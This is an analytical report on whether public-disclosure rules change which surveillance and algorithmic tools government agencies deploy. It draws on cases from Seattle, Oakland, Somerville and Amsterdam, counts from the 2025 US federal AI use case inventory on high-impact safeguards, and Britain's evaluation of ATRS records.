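Cities sometimes abandon surveillance tools even when they have no surveillance ordinance. In 2012, activists in Seattle learned that police had acquired two drones and other surveillance equipment without public notice. The police gave up the drones after a public outcry. After reporters revealed a wireless network that could track phones, the police deactivated it. Seattle passed its first surveillance ordinance in 2013, partly in response. If the same events had happened a few years later, observers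 could easily have credited the ordinance.

Despite that first ordinance, Seattle police secretly bought another tool, Geofeedia, which monitors social media posts, without the council's approval. The public learned of the purchase from the press in 2016, and the city replaced the law with a stronger one the following year.

The most persuasive examples of disclosure changing what agencies deployed are proposals that officials or sponsors withdrew during review. In Oakland, the Chamber of Commerce proposed a $75,000 grant for cameras in Chinatown that would have shared footage with the police. After the Privacy Advisory Commission indicated that it could not recommend the grant, the sponsors withdrew the proposal, and the money went to street lighting. This sequence suggests that the review affected the outcome, although residents might have defeated the cameras without a commission.

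Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* describes a similar case in Somerville, where the police withdrew requests for plate readers and for BriefCam, which analyzes video, after the city council pushed back during the review of their impact reports. Restore the Fourth campaigns for these ordinances, and its short account does not establish whether the police later got similar tools another way.

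In another Oakland case, the commission's review of a crime analysis product revealed that it included predictive policing, which forecasts where crimes will occur or who will commit them. This discovery led the commission to propose a ban on predictive policing, and the council adopted one in January 2021. It is not known whether the police would have used the feature.

Seattle's gunshot detector is a weaker example. The city took public comments on the detector, cameras and the real-time crime center between February and April 2024. On 31 May, seven weeks after the comment period closed, the mayor announced that the detector would not go ahead. The city's register does not include a reason. The comments may have influenced the mayor, but so may cost or doubts about how well the detector worked, and the other two proposals went ahead after the same process.

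On 19 March 2026, Seattle Mayor Katie Wilson ordered a pause in the city's use of plate readers until it could bring its policies into line with new state rules, according to the Everett Post. The readers had already been through the city's review, and the council had approved them and had expanded the program in 2024. Because the stated reason for the pause was the state rules, it should not be counted as an effect of the city's ordinance.

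The same caution applies to a before-and-after comparison from Oakland. At a February 2020 meeting, a resident told the commission that police had used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to locate phones, dozens of times in 2007 but only three times since the ordinance passed in 2018. He credited the ordinance, but courts also changed their approach in the meantime. Fidler notes that federal courts took more than ten years to begin consistently requiring warrants for these devices, a change that could have reduced their use everywhere.

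Several US cities canceled Flock contracts in 2025 and 2026, and the cause of each cancellation needs checking. If a city without an ordinance canceled after reporters revealed that federal agents had searched its data, the reporting is the more likely cause. If a required audit or annual report revealed the searches, the mandate deserves at least part of the credit. San Diego had a mandate, a critical advisory board and a crowd of opponents at its council meeting, but still kept its license plate readers. A list of cancellations would exaggerate the effect of disclosure if it left out cities that had similar debates and renewed their contracts.

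The Dutch government has not made registering algorithms a legal duty, so Amsterdam's decision to abandon its model for detecting welfare fraud is not evidence about the effect of binding registration rules. If publishing information about the model contributed to that decision, the case would be evidence that voluntary openness can affect what an agency deploys. A less willing city might not behave the same way under a mandate.

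### What the 2025 US inventory shows about safeguards

The US federal AI inventory is tied to a rule that could directly change what agencies deploy, because it requires them to apply safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* reorganizes OMB's consolidated 2025 file, which lists 3,611 uses from 41 agencies. Agencies labeled 445 of these (12%) high-impact.

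The table shows what agencies reported about eight safeguards for those 445 uses.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Human failsafe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
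| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Public consultation | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |

AI Analytics states that about seven in ten agencies "have said nothing at all" on each safeguard, but these figures count uses, not agencies, and a few agencies may account for most of the blanks. The Department of Veterans Affairs (215) and the Justice Department (114) together have 74% of all high-impact uses.

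AI Analytics emphasizes that a blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing. The agency may have the safeguard but have failed to report it, or it may not have had to answer. OMB required these answers only for high-impact uses already deployed, and many of the 445 may still be in development or have ended.

The full inventory lists 1,040 of its 3,611 uses, or 29%, as deployed. If the same share of high-impact uses were deployed, about 128 would have needed answers, and agencies gave answers for 127 or 128 uses on every safeguard. Almost all the blanks could therefore be legitimate. But the match may be a coincidence, since the mix of stages may differ between high-impact uses and others, such as weather models and chatbots.

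Another figure suggests that some of the blanks were real omissions. Das and colleagues found that fewer than one in five high-impact uses reported established operator training. AI Analytics counts 45 such uses, or 35% of the 127 with an answer. If Das and colleagues counted the same 45 and calculated their share only from uses that had to answer, then more than 225 uses had to answer, so at least 99 of the blanks should have been filled in.

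The choice of denominator matters most for appeals. Of all 445 uses, 16 (4%) had an established appeal process. The share rises to 16 of 94, or 17%, after excluding blank answers and uses where agencies considered an appeal inapplicable. Even 17% is low for tools that can significantly affect people's rights or safety.

The "established" answers also need some caution, because agencies described their own safeguards and the inventory does not verify them. An agency might count a short online course as operator training. Das and colleagues found that agencies often named in their entries who could review or correct a tool's output but rarely explained how officials weighed that output against other evidence.

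### Growth, retirement and missing identifiers

The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025, according to Das and colleagues. Vota's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an analysis written with the AI model Claude, reports that the Justice Department's inventory grew by 1,507% in one year, and attributes most of the increase to a more thorough search that reached offices that had never reported before. Growth in the inventory therefore does not show that agencies deployed five times as much AI, or that disclosure failed to restrain them.

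The 2025 file lists 314 retired uses. Some agencies may have ended a tool because they could not justify it in public, but software projects also often end for lack of money, staff or results. AI Analytics' counts by stage total only 3,273, which leaves 338 uses without a clear stage.

Researchers can't reliably identify discontinued tools by looking for entries that disappeared. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, so Das and colleagues matched entries by title and description. They linked 1,332 of the 2,133 uses from 2024 to an entry in 2025. Agencies may have discontinued the other 801 (38%), or they may have renamed, merged or split them. If agencies had to give each use a permanent number, anyone could count the tools they dropped and ask why.

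### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI, but they had to publish their lists for the inventory by late January. An agency that reported in January that it was still working on an impact assessment had not necessarily broken any rule.

An agency that was not ready by April could obtain a waiver, suspend or retire the tool, or decide that it was not high-impact. No government-wide count of these choices seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether the deadline led any agency to stop using a tool.

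Agencies mostly got more time to comply at the previous deadline. By December 2024 they had identified 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 of these had received extensions of up to a year, according to Vota. Vota calls this a "91 percent non-compliance rate", which is too harsh because an extension is official permission to finish later. Still, the extensions suggest that this first deadline rarely forced agencies to switch off a tool whose safeguards were incomplete.

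Relabeling is the hardest response to interpret. In the 2025 inventory, agencies classified 110 uses as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact. That is about one in five of the 555 uses labeled either this way or as high-impact. Agencies had to justify each of these 110 classifications in writing.

Some of these decisions could reflect a real effect on how agencies used their tools. Suppose an agency used a score to decide automatically which benefit claims to deny, then began having an official investigate every claim independently. The score might no longer be a principal basis for the decision, and the new label would reflect the tool's smaller role. If the agency changed only the description, claimants would face the same tool with fewer safeguards.

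A specific published reason could help readers tell these cases apart, but agencies seldom gave one when they dropped the earlier rights and safety labels. The next inventory will provide a better test if researchers can trace all 445 high-impact uses from 2025 and count how many gained safeguards, how many were retired, and how many kept running under a different label.

### Britain's evaluation of public trust

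In March 2026 Britain's Government Digital Service analyzed published ATRS records to determine how well they increase public understanding of the government's algorithmic tools and trust in them, not whether they changed what agencies deployed. According to its progress page, the work provided insights for future reporting, but the page gives no results.

Analyzing records can show whether they are clear and complete. To measure whether records increase trust, researchers also need to ask people. For example, they could randomly assign people to read either a record or only a short description of the same tool, then compare how much each group trusts the tool.

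Even a well-designed trust study would not measure whether disclosure changed what agencies deployed. A department could gain the public's trust by publishing a reassuring record without changing its tool. A clear record might instead reveal a serious flaw and reduce trust, and the department might then withdraw the tool. In a trust study, that drop in trust would look like a failure of transparency, even though disclosure is supposed to work this way under the theory of targeted transparency.

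The Government Digital Service is well placed to study whether disclosure changes what agencies deploy, because its staff help public bodies identify their tools and write the records. They could note each time a department changes, delays or abandons a tool during that work, and ask the officials responsible why. Dutch civil servants reported having second thoughts about systems while registering them, and these notes would show how often such doubts lead to changes.
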